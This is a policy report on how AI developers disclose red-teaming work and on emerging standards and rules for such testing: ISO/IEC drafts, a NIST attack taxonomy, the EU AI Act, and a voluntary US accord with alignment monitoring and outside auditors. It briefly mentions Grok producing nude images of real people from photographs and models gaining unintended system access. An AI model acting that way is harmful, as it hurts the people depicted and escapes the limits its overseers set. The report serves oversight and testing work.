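Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Publishing working attacks would help attackers, and publishing results on child abuse material could expose testers to legal trouble. Those reasons don't apply to the number of testers, the hours they worked, the languages they spoke or the number of failures they confirmed. Publishing these would do OpenAI little harm and would let outsiders distinguish a serious search from a token one.

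Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises and found that disclosure varied just as much among other developers. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises, while OpenAI and DeepMind published examples from GPT-4 and Gopher but not the complete sets. Anthropic's attacks were text, and a comparable release of pictures or recordings would be harder because the people in them would have to consent and some of the results might be illegal to distribute.

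### Formal standards

A standard could settle what a developer has to disclose, and work on one has begun, but slowly. ISO/IEC 42119-7, part of a series on testing AI, is devoted to red teaming. Its planned scope covers terminology, the choice of objectives and attacks, methods, reporting, and how red teaming fits into a system's life cycle. ISO/IEC describes the guidance as "technology-agnostic" and applicable to all types of AI system.

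This wording brings image, audio and video models within the scope, but it may not help much in testing them. Advice that applies equally to a spam filter and a voice assistant can cover defining objectives and recording findings, but it is unlikely to specify how many speakers to use or whether a person has to listen to the replies. A team would find it hard to fall short of such general guidance. The document will also be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development.

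The red-teaming part of ISO's AI testing series is some way from publication. In June 2026, 14 months after the project was registered, ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. Publication is stage 60. The committee had already published its general overview of AI testing, and a part on verification and validation had reached stage 50, when members vote on approval.

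Part 8 of the series will be more specific, but it covers only generative systems that take in text and produce text. It deals with assessing their quality and safety, and red teaming is among its methods. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), Singapore proposed Part 8, and the committee considered it in April at a meeting of more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies. ISO notes that a working group has prepared a draft. If both parts go ahead as planned, a company testing a written chatbot will have general guidance and a document with requirements for its type of product, while a company testing a voice assistant will have only the general guidance.

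In the United States, NIST is working on vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy published on 9 November, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It is meant to give later standards a common language. The draft's use of "SI systems" shows how difficult that can be. Six weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that ISO's committee does not use.

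A taxonomy built around attackers fits accidents poorly, as do OWASP's phases. If later standards use the taxonomy's categories as a checklist, testers could complete it without considering users who mean no harm.

### Legal and voluntary demands

Some developers are legally required to test their models even before there is a standard for doing so. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, places this duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Singh and colleagues explain that these developers must disclose their adversarial testing measures. The duties have applied since August 2025. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document which modalities a model takes in and produces, but its testing duty does not specify any modalities.

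The duty is still useful for multimodal products, because a regulator could compare the two lists and ask why a model that accepts video was tested only with text. But the duty depends on how much risk the whole model poses, so it may not cover a specialised voice-cloning program, even though such a program could help a fraudster more than a much larger model with good safeguards.

In the United States, the main demand is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page agreement that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It has four layers:

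- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

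The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may have little to examine in their first reviews.

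The accord could improve independence somewhat. An outside auditor has less reason than an employee to protect a launch date, but the company chooses the auditor and can presumably switch to another the next year. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish what auditors find. An auditor who reports only to the board might make the product safer without helping customers or researchers judge it.

The risks Mascellino lists are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. None is tied to a modality. Auditors should still test more than text, because pictures can also convey dangerous biological knowledge, as OpenAI found with Images 2.0. The list omits fraud with cloned voices and fake nudes of real people. Elon Musk signed for xAI, so the company could meet every deadline without showing that its model Grok no longer undresses people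 in photographs.

Laws on particular kinds of media tend to regulate content rather than testing. The EU's ban on nudification apps restricts what a product may do, and the UK's planned testing defence would permit certain tests but not require them.

The deadlines will also strain the workforce. Six of the largest AI companies have three months from signing to find auditors, and others will want the same people. An auditing firm from the security industry may be well prepared to test whether a model can break into a network, but to judge a voice assistant it would also need people who can listen in many languages and recognise when a kind tone is harmful. Microsoft's alliance with universities and regional specialists is one way to find them, but its network serves one company and doesn't give people a qualification that other employers could recognise.

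### How many organisations test more than text?

In a 2023 survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of the 51 respondents agreed that the laboratories building the most advanced AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The respondents were experts from those laboratories, academia and civil society. The survey question measured opinion, so the result doesn't show how many laboratories actually hire outside testers.

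Other figures measure activity, but Microsoft's count of its operations covers one unusually well-resourced company, and Srivastava and colleagues' count of multimodal work covers research papers. Neither count measures how many organisations test images, sound or video, so they don't show that multimodal red teaming is now common.

The answer would also depend heavily on which companies a survey asked. Suppose that 100 companies reply, 60 say they red team their AI products, 30 have products that accept pictures, and 10 of those 30 have tested them with pictures. It would be accurate to report that 60% of companies red team, or that 10% test with pictures, but the most informative figure is the 10 out of 30 that tested an input their customers can use. Even that figure would count a company that uploaded three photographs the same as one that spent 180 hours on doctored documents, unless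 the survey also asked about hours, languages and whether anyone looked at the results.
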